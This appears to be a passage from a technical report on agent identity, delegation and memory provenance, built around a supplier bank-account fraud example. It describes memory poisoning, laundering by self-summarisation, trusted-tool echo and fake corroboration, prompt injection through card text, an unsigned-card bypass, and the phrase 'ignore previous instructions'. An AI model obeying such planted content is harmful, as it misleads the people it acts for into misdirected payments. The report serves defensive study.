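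Chernov is right about this gap, and conditions are easy to get wrong. In one of the specification's own examples, the text describes a policy that allows general research, but the code beneath it permits only health, medical or biomedical use. A person might notice the mismatch, but an agent that read only the code would enforce a different policy from the one described.

Chernov's solution is an add-on to Croissant that allows only five kinds of test, such as whether a value is above a minimum or belongs to a list. Software must refuse a request if it cannot evaluate a condition, and must record what it checked. Chernov tried this on three dataset descriptions that controlled a real bioinformatics pipeline, where it added about 12 microseconds to a decision that took 119. The trial was small, but the refusal rule is easy to copy. If the price dataset came with a condition that the purchasing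 agent's software did not recognise, the agent could hold the order and ask a person.

The main objection to cards is that publishers write them about their own data and hardly anyone checks. This matters most when the publisher has something to gain from a false card. A stranger who uploads poisoned data can describe it as carefully reviewed, and even a legal duty to disclose sources would have little effect on someone who cannot be identified. The agent also reads the card's free text, so an attacker could use it for prompt injection.

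The objection is weaker when the recipient knows the publisher and can enforce its commitments. The manufacturer's contract could require the sourcing firm to sign its cards, label estimated prices, and produce the original quotes on request. A false card would then breach the contract, and the manufacturer would have a signed copy of it. With an anonymous dataset from a public registry, the purchasing agent should rely on the entries it can recompute and treat the rest as unconfirmed.

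## How can a recipient know which agent it is dealing with?

A contract gives the manufacturer some hold over the sourcing firm, but only if the agent that sent the price dataset really belongs to that firm. Checking this is complicated because "which agent" can mean at least five things:

- the legal operator, meaning the company or person answerable for the agent
- the deployed service, such as the sourcing firm's price agent with its particular instructions and tools
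- the version of the AI model behind the service
- the running instance, which may be one of thousands of copies
- the user on whose behalf the agent acts

If a payment is sent to the wrong party, the manufacturer's lawyers need to know who operates the agent, while engineers investigating a hijacked agent need to know which running instance was involved. Anyone worried about subliminal learning needs to know which model the agent uses. Even specialists mix these up. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that people at a recent internet standards meeting were still discussing whether a common type of identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it.

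Many companies don't give their agents separate identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations do, while 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which are password-like strings that let any holder use a service. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a purchasing assistant that runs on an existing account with broad permissions. It changes suppliers' bank details during a routine data "fix", and the finance system approves the changes automatically. The agent has no named sponsor, and investigators can't get a clear account of what happened from its logs.

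### Signed agent cards

Agents that use the A2A protocol introduce themselves with an agent card. This is a small file that lists the agent's name, its provider, the tasks it offers, the address for sending it requests and the ways a caller can log in. An operator can sign the card, and a recipient would then use it as follows:

1. The purchasing agent downloads the card from the sourcing firm's website.
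2. It finds the public key for the signature and checks that the key belongs to the firm.
3. It checks the signature against the card's contents.
4. It contacts the agent at the address on the card, using one of the listed login methods.

A2A makes signing agent cards optional and does not specify whose keys a recipient should trust. The root of trust (what a recipient must accept before any other check is meaningful) is often the firm's domain name and its web certificate. Checking that the key belongs to the firm is essential because an impostor's card can point to the impostor's own key, and the signature will still verify.

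A2A also has no revocation system of its own for cards. The sourcing firm can replace the card or stop publishing the key, but a recipient that saved an old copy may keep using it. *Agent Identity*, by shuji-bonji, reports that the Linux Foundation counted more than 150 organisations supporting the protocol in April 2026, though this count does not show how many of them sign their cards.

### Workload identities and OAuth

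The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) identifies running programs. When a copy of the sourcing firm's agent starts, software called SPIRE examines it from the outside, checking details such as which machine it runs on and which account it runs under. If these match an entry the firm's administrators have registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate naming the agent. The agent presents the certificate whenever it connects to another program, and SPIRE renews it automatically.

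In SPIFFE, the root of trust is the firm's own issuing key, so the manufacturer would have to get that key from the firm and add it to its trust list. To revoke an identity, administrators delete its entry and wait for the last certificate to expire, which often takes an hour or less. SPIFFE is the only scheme that Otsuka and colleagues rate as production-ready in their comparison. However, companies mainly use it inside their own networks, and it does not specify what an agent is allowed to do.

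OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, handles permission. The manufacturer could use it to let the sourcing firm's agent deliver prices:

1. The agent asks the manufacturer's authorisation server for access and proves its identity, perhaps with its SPIFFE certificate.
2. The server issues a token that lists the permitted actions, the system that should accept it and an expiry time.
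3. The agent presents the token with each delivery.
4. The receiving system checks the token and refuses anything outside the permitted actions.

With such a token, the agent could upload prices but not edit a supplier's bank details. The authorisation server is the root of trust. It can cancel a token early, but a system that checks tokens without contacting the server may accept a cancelled one until it expires.

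OAuth is already used across the web, but many of its tokens work for anyone who holds them, including a thief. *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends an extension that also makes the sender prove possession of a private key. It also warns that users often give agents their passwords instead of delegating access. A recipient then sees the user's name and may not realise that an agent is involved.

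### Decentralised identifiers and credentials

A decentralised identifier is a name whose owner controls the associated keys without needing an account with a central provider. On its own it shows only that the same key holder has come back. To connect it with a company, the owner needs verifiable credentials, the signed statements that W3C's format describes. For the sourcing firm, the process might look like this:

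1. The firm creates an identifier and publishes a document with its public keys.
2. An issuer, such as a business registry, confirms who the firm is and signs a credential linking the identifier to the registered company.
3. The firm signs a second credential, which links its agent's own identifier to the firm.
4. The purchasing agent sends a random number, and the other agent signs it to prove that it holds the right key.
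5. The purchasing agent checks both credentials, their revocation status and the issuer's place on its trust list.

This design can identify the legal operator more reliably than the other designs. Only the identifiers are decentralised, since the manufacturer still has to trust the business registry and the place where the firm publishes its keys. An issuer can revoke a credential through its public status list, and the firm can replace a stolen key by updating its document.

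Identity credentials for agents are at an early stage of deployment. AGNTCY's *Identity* describes an open framework that gives credentials to agents, MCP servers and whole systems of agents. McConvey's *Agents are going rogue* (2026) lists GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, among the organisations working on similar trust layers. Otsuka and colleagues found that existing products use incompatible credential formats and roots of trust, so a credential that one company's agent carries may be useless to another's.

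### Names and registries

The Agent Name Service is a proposed directory for agents, modelled on the system that turns domain names into network addresses. An operator applies for a name that indicates the agent's provider, function and version. A registration authority checks the application, a certificate authority issues a certificate for the name, and the directory stores the agent's address and keys. A recipient looks up the name, checks the directory's signature on the answer and then checks the agent's certificate.

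The registry's operators are the root of trust. They can revoke a certificate or delete a name, although saved lookups may remain in use for a while. Companies including GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names, are building on the idea, but no registry yet covers most agents.

IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document, not a standard), proposes several competing registrars instead of one. Agents with keys in a hardware security component would get the highest trust tier, and software-only agents could join at a lower one. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, wants digital identities for agents but says federal agencies have no unified system for them.

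The table shows which of the five meanings each scheme covers.

| Scheme | Legal operator | Deployed service | Model version | Running instance | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card | Named, but only as reliable as the key's link to the firm | Yes | No | No | No |
| SPIFFE | Indirectly, through the owner of the issuing key | Yes | No | Yes, if the names are specific enough | No |
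| OAuth token | Sometimes | Yes, as the registered client | No | Rarely | Yes, if the agent uses delegation |
| Decentralised identifier with credentials | Yes, if a trusted issuer checked it | Yes | Only as a claim | Possible | Possible |
| Agent Name Service | Depends on the registry's checks | Yes | No; the version is the agent's own | No | No |

The model column is the weakest. An operator can state which model its agent uses, and a credential can protect that statement from changes, but a distant recipient has no practical way to confirm that the statement is true. Otsuka and colleagues point out that model cards, the usual documents describing a model, don't cryptographically guarantee that the deployed model is the one described. If the sourcing firm switched to a cheaper model, its agent's card, certificate and name could all stay the same.

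### A genuine agent with a false card

An agent can prove its runtime identity and still serve a card that somebody has altered. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes this problem in Rossoctl, an open-source system for managing agents. Rossoctl already used SPIFFE to identify each running agent before trusting its card. But before an agent serves its card, a developer writes it, an automated process packages it, and a registry or configuration file stores it. An attacker who gets into that storage can change the card to send requests to another address or describe tools falsely. SPIFFE would still identify the agent correctly, because it checks only the running program.

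Red Hat's developers therefore added a second signature. The automated process that builds a card signs it through Sigstore and records the source repository and exact revision. Before accepting the card, Rossoctl checks the signature, the log entry, and whether the expected repository and workflow produced the card. SPIFFE then shows that the card matches the agent serving it. The software puts the card into a standard layout before hashing it, so that a difference in spacing does not change the hash and cause a false alarm.

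The current version of Rossoctl blocks a card with a bad Sigstore signature but accepts one with no Sigstore signature, even in strict mode, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. An attacker who can replace a signed card could therefore bypass the check by leaving the signature out. The manufacturer could close this gap by keeping a list of agents that have switched to signed cards and refusing unsigned ones from them.

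Red Hat describes the work as experimental and not part of a supported product. Its developers acknowledge that neither signature proves an agent can do what its card advertises. For example, a card might advertise "verified supplier prices" when the agent uses a language model to guess them.

### What has NIST proposed?

In February 2026, NIST, whose security guidance influences what many companies buy and build, released the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It outlines a project with five areas of interest: distinguishing agents from people, controlling what agents may do, linking them to the users who delegate authority to them, logging their actions, and tracking the data that flows through them.

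The work on data flows is the closest to provenance. It would record where an agent's prompts and input data came from and use that record to decide what the agent may do. The manufacturer could use such a record to enforce its rule against changing payment details based on an unsigned email.

The paper consists mostly of questions, including how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to connect that action to a person's approval. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. But the first phase of the work covers only agents inside an enterprise, where the operator has more control, and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. The manufacturer could use the results to manage its own purchasing agent, but they would help much less with a stranger's agent.

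NIST drew on these comments for its August post on familiar identity mistakes. In October, it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a set of principles for people designing such systems, by Booth and three colleagues (2026).

### Passing permission from agent to agent

Delegation through several agents is among the hardest problems in this area. Suppose the manufacturer lets its purchasing agent request quotes and spend up to €20,000, and that agent asks a second agent to collect quotes for bolts. The second agent should be able to request those quotes but not spend anything. In a safe chain, each agent passes on only permissions it has received. If *P*₀ is the set of actions the manufacturer allows, *P*₁ the set its agent passes on, and *P*₂ the set the second agent passes to a third, then *P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂.

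A recipient at the end of the chain needs evidence that every step followed this rule. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard that provides it. OAuth has an extension for exchanging one token for another, and the new token can list the earlier agents in the chain. Under the extension, however, the receiving system should base its decision on the current agent and treat the earlier ones as information only. NIST's August post points to Transaction Tokens, a design still in development that would carry details of the original authorisation along the chain and help ensure that permissions narrow.

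It is safer for a company to let its agents delegate and record the delegation than to forbid it. If an agent has no approved way to pass on a small part of its authority, its developer may give a second agent the first one's full credentials, and the recipient can no longer tell them apart. Karp (2026) opposes bans on delegation in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, and the widespread sharing of passwords gives some reason to agree. *Who's Minding the Agent?*, from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, calls for logs of who authorised what, when, and through which intermediaries.

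### A note that arrives second-hand

Even a perfect chain of permissions would not show who wrote the note about the supplier's bank account. Suppose a freight broker's agent writes the note and sends it to the sourcing firm's agent, which copies it word for word, signs it and sends it to the purchasing agent. All the checks succeed, but none of them identifies the broker. The SPIFFE certificate identifies the sourcing firm's agent, the signature matches that agent's key, and the OAuth token allows the agent to deliver notes.

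The sourcing firm's agent only passed on the new account number it had received, but the manufacturer might reasonably assume that the firm had confirmed it, since the firm negotiates with the supplier. The token does not help because it records who may act for whom. Here the manufacturer gave permission to deliver the note and the broker supplied its contents, so even a complete record of the permission would not show where the contents came from.

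The sourcing firm's agent could add a line saying the note came from the broker. This would be useful, but the purchasing agent would have no evidence for it beyond the relaying agent's claim. If the relaying agent were hijacked, it could invent the note and attribute it to the broker.

It would be better for the broker's agent to sign the note first and for the relay to forward the signed original inside its own signed message. The purchasing agent could then check both signatures. The relay could not alter the note without invalidating the broker's signature, but it could still withhold or delay it. The broker should therefore include the date and the intended recipients in the signed text, so that nobody can present an old note as new or send it to a company it was not meant for. The manufacturer, which may never have dealt with the broker before, would also need a way to recognise the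 broker's key.

Two valid signatures would still not justify changing the account, because the broker carries the supplier's goods but has no authority over the supplier's bank details. Identifying the author is useful here mainly because it shows the purchasing agent that the note came from a freight company, which gives the agent a clear reason to contact the supplier before paying.

### One operator with a thousand agents

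Identity schemes make it easy to tell two agents apart, but not to tell whether the same person controls both. Creating a new key takes a fraction of a second, so one fraudster can pose as any number of agents, which is known as a Sybil attack. If the purchasing agent accepts a price once five agents have confirmed it, one dishonest seller can run all five. The seller can also abandon an identity after a fraud and return under a new one with no bad history.

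A large number of identities is not suspicious in itself. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities that found 144 of them for every human identity in company systems. A recipient should therefore count operators instead of agents, and treat five confirmations from one company as one.

This requires an issuer that checks who the operators are. Kalyanasundaram argues in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that every agent's identity should include a link to an accountable owner. But one person can own several companies, and registering them is cheap in some places. Hardware keys, which the Internet-Draft favours, raise the cost of each identity, but an attacker can buy more devices.

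Making identities more expensive mainly helps against attacks that need many of them. A €10 registration fee would make 10,000 false identities cost €100,000, which might deter someone from flooding a public registry with fake reviews. It would not deter a thief who needs one identity to divert a €50,000 payment. For payments, the manufacturer needs to recognise the particular supplier, which it can usually do from an existing contract.

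### When the right agent does the wrong thing

Identifying an agent does not make it trustworthy, since a hijacked or mistaken agent still has valid credentials. Otsuka and colleagues add that AI agents can respond differently to the same input, so confirming an agent's identity cannot guarantee how it will behave. They therefore treat identity as an ongoing comparison between what an operator declares about an agent and how the agent behaves.

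This objection is correct, and nobody should treat a valid certificate as permission to act. Identity is still useful because it lets the recipient limit the damage and trace it afterwards. If a hijacked agent's token covers only price deliveries, the agent can do no more than send false prices. If the sourcing firm learns of the hijack, it can revoke that agent's access without shutting down its others, and the manufacturer can search its records for everything the agent sent. These measures work only if each agent has its own key.

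The manufacturer may also be able to recover its losses, because it knows which company to approach. An agent has no legal standing of its own, but its operator can have assets, insurance and a contract, which give it a reason to supervise the agent carefully. Relying on the operator works well between established firms but badly with a new company that its owner can easily abandon.

### Identifying agents without tracking people

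The information that makes an agent accountable can also expose its user. Flanagan gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Airline websites have long been able to see which flights people look at, but an agent's requests could also reveal what the person is trying to do. If the agent used the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine those requests into a detailed profile. Suppliers that recognised the manufacturer's purchasing agent wherever it went could likewise compare its enquiries, work out that the manufacturer was running short of a part, and raise their prices.

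Flanagan proposes separating authority from identity. A service can often confirm that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave that permission. A hotel, for example, needs to know that payment is guaranteed, but it may not need the name of the traveller's employer.

Selective disclosure is one way to do this. The issuer of a credential adds a different random number to each statement, hashes each result and signs the list of hashes. The holder can later reveal one statement and its random number, and the recipient can check that their hash is on the signed list. The other statements remain hidden, and the random numbers prevent the recipient from guessing them by hashing likely answers. The sourcing firm's agent could use this method to prove that it works for a registered company without revealing its other clients.

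This hides the statements, but two recipients can still compare the signed lists and see that they came from the same credential. The holder can avoid this by using each credential only once, or by using a newer kind of signature that produces a different proof each time. The best-known signatures of this kind rely on elliptic curves, so anyone planning to adopt them should wait to learn whether the weaknesses disclosed in December affect them.

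An agent can also use a separate identifier for each recipient, but this makes it harder to spot one operator posing as many. An issuer could solve much of this by giving each operator one identifier per recipient. A recipient would then recognise that all of an operator's agents belong to the same operator, but could not match them with the identifiers that other recipients see. The issuer could still link these identifiers, so its records would need strong protection.

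For many transactions, recipients need to identify only the operator. A travel company could sign its agents' requests in its own name and keep the customer's identity on record in case a court or a serious dispute requires disclosure. A hotel receiving a request could hold the company responsible without learning who else the customer's agent had contacted. This arrangement does not protect the privacy of people who run agents on their own computers, because they are both operator and user. They would need a credential from an intermediary that vouches for them without naming them.

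## Does provenance survive when agents summarise and pass on memories?

A signature can show which agent sent the note about the supplier's bank account, but only while the recipient still has the text that the sender signed. Agents often don't keep that text, because to save space they have a language model condense what they read into short notes, and later sessions see only the notes. If the purchasing agent reads the sourcing firm's note and stores "The supplier's new account ends in 4417", the new sentence has a different hash, so the firm's signature isn't valid for it. The sentence also doesn't mention the firm. Memory is harder to trace than datasets or skills, which usually arrive as files that an agent has no need to rewrite.

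Attackers can exploit this through memory poisoning, which means planting material in an agent's memory in one session to cause a harmful action in a later one. Weeks may pass between the sessions, and the material may look harmless throughout.

### How often does a summary lose its source?

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had models turn web pages, emails and messages from outsiders into memories, which an agent then used in a later task. In one set of banking, travel and office tasks, a small Qwen model wrote the memories. In 99% of the malicious cases, the memory presented the outsider's material as the user's history or as an established procedure. Only 8.3% of the cases led to an unauthorised action during the test, but the other memories would still misstate their origin the next time an agent retrieved them.

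The instructions for these summaries did not include tracking sources. Asking for source notes in the text did not by itself protect against attacks. In 30 malicious cases, attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time with such notes and 86.7% without them.

When a conversation gets too long, widely used coding agents replace the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. In every one, the agent inserted the summary as a message from the user. Software that checks an agent's actions against the user's requests can then mistake summarised text from a document for the user's own words.

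One of their tests closely resembles the bank-account note. The user states whom to pay for the rent, an attacker's notice gives a different account number as plain fact, and the user later asks the agent to pay. Fei and colleagues used Progent, a tool that works out an agent's permissions from the user's request. Permissions fixed at the start let the agent finish only 12% of later tasks, so they departed from the developers' setup and had Progent work out new permissions for each request. When Progent worked from a leading model's summary, the permissions allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, or 59% with a different model writing the permissions. The permissions never allowed that payment when Progent worked from the user's own words.

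The summarising models often flagged injected instructions, since an order addressed to an AI looks out of place in a rent notice. They rarely flagged the false account number, because it looked just like a real one. Fei and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. Let *p*_L be the probability that a check accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. If the check sees only text, without reliable evidence of who wrote which part, then

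*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the texts the check would receive in the two cases. It is 0 if forged and legitimate records look identical, and 1 if they can always be told apart. If a fraudster copies the supplier's usual wording closely enough to bring the distance near 0, a check that accepts 95% of real notices will also accept about 95% of forged ones. A better model cannot beat this bound, so the check needs evidence from outside the text.

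### Signing the whole memory

A signed record of how each memory came about could provide such evidence. *Portable Agent Memory* (Ravindran, 2026) proposes a format for moving an agent's memory from one company's system to another's. The format covers past events, facts, learned procedures, current goals and settings such as the agent's preferences. Each entry has a hash of its content as its identifier and lists the identifiers of its "parents", the earlier entries it came from. The operator signs a root hash that covers everything.

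A recipient verifies the memory in three phases:

1. It recomputes the hash of every entry and compares it with the entry's identifier.
2. It checks that every listed parent exists, that at least one entry has no parents, and that no entry is its own ancestor.
3. It recomputes the root hash and checks the operator's signature on it.

In Ravindran's tests, this method caught all 1,000 changes to single fields and all 500 changes to parent links. The signature uses Ed25519, which relies on elliptic curves, so the current doubts about those curves apply to it.

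The format also preserves much of the memory's usefulness. Ravindran measured this with a transfer score, the receiving agent's success rate on a task divided by the original agent's rate before the transfer. In a pilot with 50 tasks and three pairs of older models, Ravindran reports scores of 0.83 to 0.92, though the detailed table includes one score of 0.81. Agents that received no memory scored 0.28 to 0.45. These scores measure whether the receiving agent can continue the work, not whether the memory's stated history is complete.

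An incomplete history can pass all three phases. Suppose the sourcing firm's memory contains the fraudster's email as one entry and the new account number as another. The second entry should list the first as its parent, but the firm's software leaves that out. In the first phase, the hash matches because the software computed it from the entry without a parent. The second phase succeeds because every listed parent exists and an entry is allowed to have none. The third phase succeeds because the operator signed the whole collection, including the omission. The account number now looks like something the agent learned directly. Ravindran's tamper tests could not reveal this problem because they changed existing entries, and this entry was wrong when the software created it.

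Such an omission may be accidental, because a person or program has to judge which of the texts an agent has read shaped its new note. Ravindran's format also tries to stop agents from following instructions in imported memories, by marking the memories as data and neutralising phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". None of 200 attempted attacks succeeded. However, this defence wouldn't catch the false account number, because it isn't an instruction.

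### Three ways to launder a memory

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that most defences rely on evidence an attacker can change. They judge a memory either by its content or by its lineage, and an attacker can launder both in three ways:

- Self-summarisation: the agent rewrites the fraudulent message in its own words, and the link to the original disappears.
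- Trusted-tool echo: a trusted tool, such as the manufacturer's supplier database, returns something the attacker wrote.
- Manufactured corroboration: the attacker plants the same account number in several emails and web pages, so that it seems well confirmed.

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can use some sequence of the three laundering steps to raise a memory's label without anyone's consent. Formally, a defence *D* gives each memory *x* a label *D*(*x*), with the labels ordered untrusted ⊏ agent ⊏ trusted. *D* is malleable if *D*(*τ*(*x*)) ⊐ *D*(*x*) for some memory *x* and some sequence *τ* of those steps. If no such memory and sequence exist, *D* is non-malleable.

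Three theorems follow:

- T1: Any defence that decides from content, or from a lineage link that can be derived from content, is malleable and lets some attack through.
- T2: If the software does not record a memory's origin when it writes the memory, some attack gets through.
- T3: Recording the origin at that moment, and raising the label only with independent trusted confirmation or the user's fresh approval, stops every attack in the model.

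The theorems concern a small formal model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. A program searched every state the model could reach. For T3, it checked all 3,270 states and found no violation. Louck argues that T3 holds for any number of memories and sessions, because no single step can break the security condition. The program checked each kind of step, but Louck argued by hand that the model's size doesn't matter.

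T3 partly follows from a rule built into the model, which allows an action only when the security condition is already met. The proof adds that no amount of rewriting can bypass that condition. It doesn't show that a real system would label origins correctly.

### Louck's rule for actions

Louck's design puts a monitor, ordinary software outside the language model, between the agent and its memory. The monitor labels each memory by the channel it came through, never by its content. Material from untrusted outsiders may not justify actions. The agent's own notes may inform answers but not justify actions, while input from the user or a trusted tool may do both.

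If an agent writes a note based on untrusted material, the note is also untrusted, however harmless it looks. A trusted tool's output is untrusted too if any of the inputs to that call were untrusted.

When the agent proposes a payment or another consequential action, the monitor proceeds as follows:

1. It identifies the value that matters for security, such as the account number.
2. It looks for untrusted memories that led the agent to that value. If there are none, it allows the action.
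3. Otherwise, it counts the independent trusted sources that confirm the value. If there are at least two, it allows the action.
4. If there are fewer, it looks for a fresh approval from the user for this particular action. The approval specifies the tool, the value and the amount, and works only once.
5. Without such an approval, it refuses.

A fraudster gains nothing by writing "confirmed by the bank" in an email, because the monitor counts the channels through which confirmations arrive and disregards a message's description of itself.

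### What did the benchmark measure?

Louck compared this monitor with other kinds of defence on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows percentages for all eight models combined. A direct attack uses the untrusted memory as it arrived. The laundering column averages the results for the three methods.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeed | Laundered attacks that succeed | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions run without asking |
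|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Scoring the content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Lineage | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Capability control | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Louck's monitor | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The monitor stopped every attack in 192 trials of each laundering method, but with that number of trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. It also stopped every attack in a test with Mem0, a memory system that companies already use and that rewrites what it stores. Half of those attacks succeeded without the monitor.

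Tuning did not fix content scoring. In a separate test on three models, the only setting that stopped every laundered attack also blocked every legitimate action. The strictest setting tested that allowed all legitimate actions let 25.9% of the attacks succeed.

The capability-control row, which represents systems such as CaMeL and Fides that restrict what untrusted data can do within a session, is the least informative. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), who propose a competing design in *PerMIT*, object that Louck's version treats everything retrieved from memory as trusted, so its failure doesn't show that every deployment of CaMeL or Fides would fail. The objection is sound. The row is identical to the row with no defence, as one would expect from a rule that trusts the poisoned memory from the outset. A company that kept the untrusted labels on stored memories could get a very different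 result.

### Correct labels and independent sources

Louck's design depends entirely on the monitor labelling each channel correctly. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the monitor will still label its output as trusted. Requiring two sources limits the damage only when the monitor has already identified that an untrusted memory is involved, because a value that appears to come entirely from a trusted tool passes at step 2.

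Suppose the purchasing agent saves the new account number in the supplier database in March and looks it up by the supplier's name in April. The April lookup has only trusted inputs, so its output would count as trusted. The rule about inherited distrust wouldn't catch this, because it covers the inputs to the current call, not what was written to the database earlier. The manufacturer therefore has to treat the March update itself as a consequential action and apply the same five steps to it.

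A second source also adds little if it got its information from the same place as the first. Louck requires the two to have different cryptographic identities, different administrators and no shared upstream source. In a test where an attacker controlled two trusted sources under one administrator, 67% of attacks succeeded when the monitor counted the sources separately and none when it counted them as one. An attacker who controlled two independent sources still succeeded 67% of the time, until Louck required three sources.

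*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) tests whether claims are independent by tracing each one back through its lineage to its roots, the original sources that have no parents. If *R*_u and *R*_v are the sets of accepted roots for claims *u* and *v*, the claims are independent only if neither set is empty and *R*_u ∩ *R*_v = ∅. If the sourcing firm and a freight broker both report the new account number because both received the fraudster's email, their reports share a root and count once. However, the test needs complete lineage. If the broker's software omits the email and records the broker's own staff as the root, one fraudulent message will look like two independent reports.

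The monitor must also work out which memory the agent got a value from. This is easy when the account number appears unchanged in a single note, but harder when the agent pieces it together from several fragments. One of Louck's supporting experiments did this by matching text, which a determined attacker could evade.

The guarantee doesn't cover answers that trigger no action. If a memory is poisoned with the claim that a supplier often delivers late, it could still influence the purchasing agent's advice to an employee, who might then choose another supplier. Louck also excludes memory shared between agents and suggests a federation of origin authorities as a next step.

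### MemLineage: following the strongest links

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, rely on lineage, and their design shows both what Louck's criticism gets right and where it may be too harsh. Their system, MemLineage, signs every memory, records it in a Merkle log and links it to the memories that influenced it. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a new memory takes the worst level among the parents whose link is stronger than a threshold *τ*:

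trust(*c*) = max over parents *p* of **1**[*w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*] · trust(*p*).

The term **1**[…] is 1 if the link's strength exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Ouyang and Hou prove that distrust persists along any chain in which every link exceeds the threshold. If no link exceeds it, the memory counts as trusted.

This default is risky when an agent summarises its notes repeatedly. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the one before, giving 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, distrust carries through four rewrites and is lost at the fifth, even though the account number may not have changed. They therefore recommend a threshold of no more than 0.1 for chains of that length. They acknowledge that an attacker who suppresses the weights can defeat the rule, and suggest treating memories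 without strong links as untrusted where safety matters more than convenience.

That change would help against some kinds of laundering, but not all. When Louck tried it on three models, the success rate of laundering through self-summarisation fell from 78% to 0%, while laundering through trusted-tool echo still worked 74% of the time. The change also blocked every legitimate action whose lineage was unclear.

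Louck's lineage row, though, tests a simplified rule that loses the link when the agent paraphrases, not MemLineage itself. MemLineage has a coarse setting that gives full weight to everything the agent had just retrieved, whether or not it affected the new note. With that setting, an ordinary summary would stay linked to its untrusted source, much as in Louck's own design, but harmless notes would also become untrusted if the agent had just retrieved a doubtful text.

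Of the three set-ups in Ouyang and Hou's main test, only MemLineage stopped all the attacks. Signatures alone stopped poisoned entries from unknown writers, but not those the agent wrote and signed itself. The test used scripted attackers and no live language model, so it shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often a real agent would record the right links.

### A firewall for individual claims

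Xu and colleagues address the over-labelling problem by tracking each claim in a memory separately. In their "provenance firewall", a claim gets no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it. If the purchasing agent's weekly summary combined a delivery date from the manufacturer's own records with an account number from an outsider's email, only the account number would be untrusted. When the software can't determine which source supports a claim, it treats the claim as coming from the least trusted candidate.

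The platform stores the labels outside the text, where the summarising model cannot change them. For purchases and other high-risk actions, the firewall requires a recorded confirmation from the user. This is stricter than Louck's rule, which can accept two trusted sources in place of the user. In the reported tests, no unauthorised high-risk action got through while the labels were intact, and confirmed actions nearly always went ahead.

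Xu and colleagues also tested what happens when provenance labels are missing or false. With 20% of the labels missing, the firewall still blocked every attack, but it let through only 81.4% of legitimate actions. False labels were more dangerous. When 10% of the confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when 10% of the risk ratings were wrongly lowered, 11.2% did. The manufacturer would therefore need to guard the label store about as carefully as its payment system.

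### PerMIT: hiding memories until someone approves them

Jiang and colleagues' system, PerMIT, goes further and stops the agent from reading untrusted memories at all. The agent instead receives an opaque handle, such as "item 3", which reveals nothing about the content. A second model without access to tools searches the untrusted memories for the agent. If the agent wants to use item 3 in a payment, a confirmation screen shows the exact account number, its source and the user's original instruction. A person, another model or both then decide whether to approve the payment.

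This approach covers the biased advice that Louck leaves out. Jiang and colleagues prove that the agent behaves the same way in two runs, whatever the hidden memories contain, if the runs start alike, receive the same user input, make the same random choices and show the same things on the confirmation screens. The proof assistant Lean has checked the single-user core of this result and of a second theorem, which states that the user typed or approved every value that reaches a sensitive tool. Both theorems still hold if the user approves a false account number, so they don't rule out a payment to a fraudster.

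PerMIT's approvals also last longer than Louck's. Each one covers one exact value for one tool, and the agent can reuse it later without asking. An employee might approve an account for a small refund and, on another day, approve an amount of €50,000 for a different supplier. The agent could then pay €50,000 to the refund account without anyone having reviewed that payment. Louck's single-use approvals prevent this, but the user has to give approval more often, which is probably worth it for supplier payments.

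Jiang and colleagues tested attacks that lie dormant in memory, and none succeeded when language models decided what the gate approved. But at most 10% succeeded even when the gate approved everything, so these tests are weak evidence of how well the models would spot a plausible fraud.

### The bank-account note, step by step

The differences between these rules are clearer when the note passes through the manufacturer's own system. The sourcing firm's agent sends the note in March, and the purchasing agent summarises it with other supplier news. An invoice arrives in April. The table compares a lineage rule, under which memories without strong links are trusted, with a rule that binds authority to origin.

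| Step | Lineage only | Bound to origin |
|---|---|---|
| The note arrives | Labelled as external | Labelled as untrusted |
| The agent summarises it | A model rates the note's influence at 0.2, below the threshold of 0.3, so the link doesn't count | The summary inherits the untrusted label |
| The software stores the summary | Signed by the purchasing agent and labelled as trusted | Signed by the purchasing agent and labelled as untrusted |
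| The agent retrieves it in April | It looks like the agent's own reliable note | It appears with its label, and the agent may mention it |
| The agent prepares the payment | The payment goes to the fraudster | The software finds no trusted source for the account and asks an employee |

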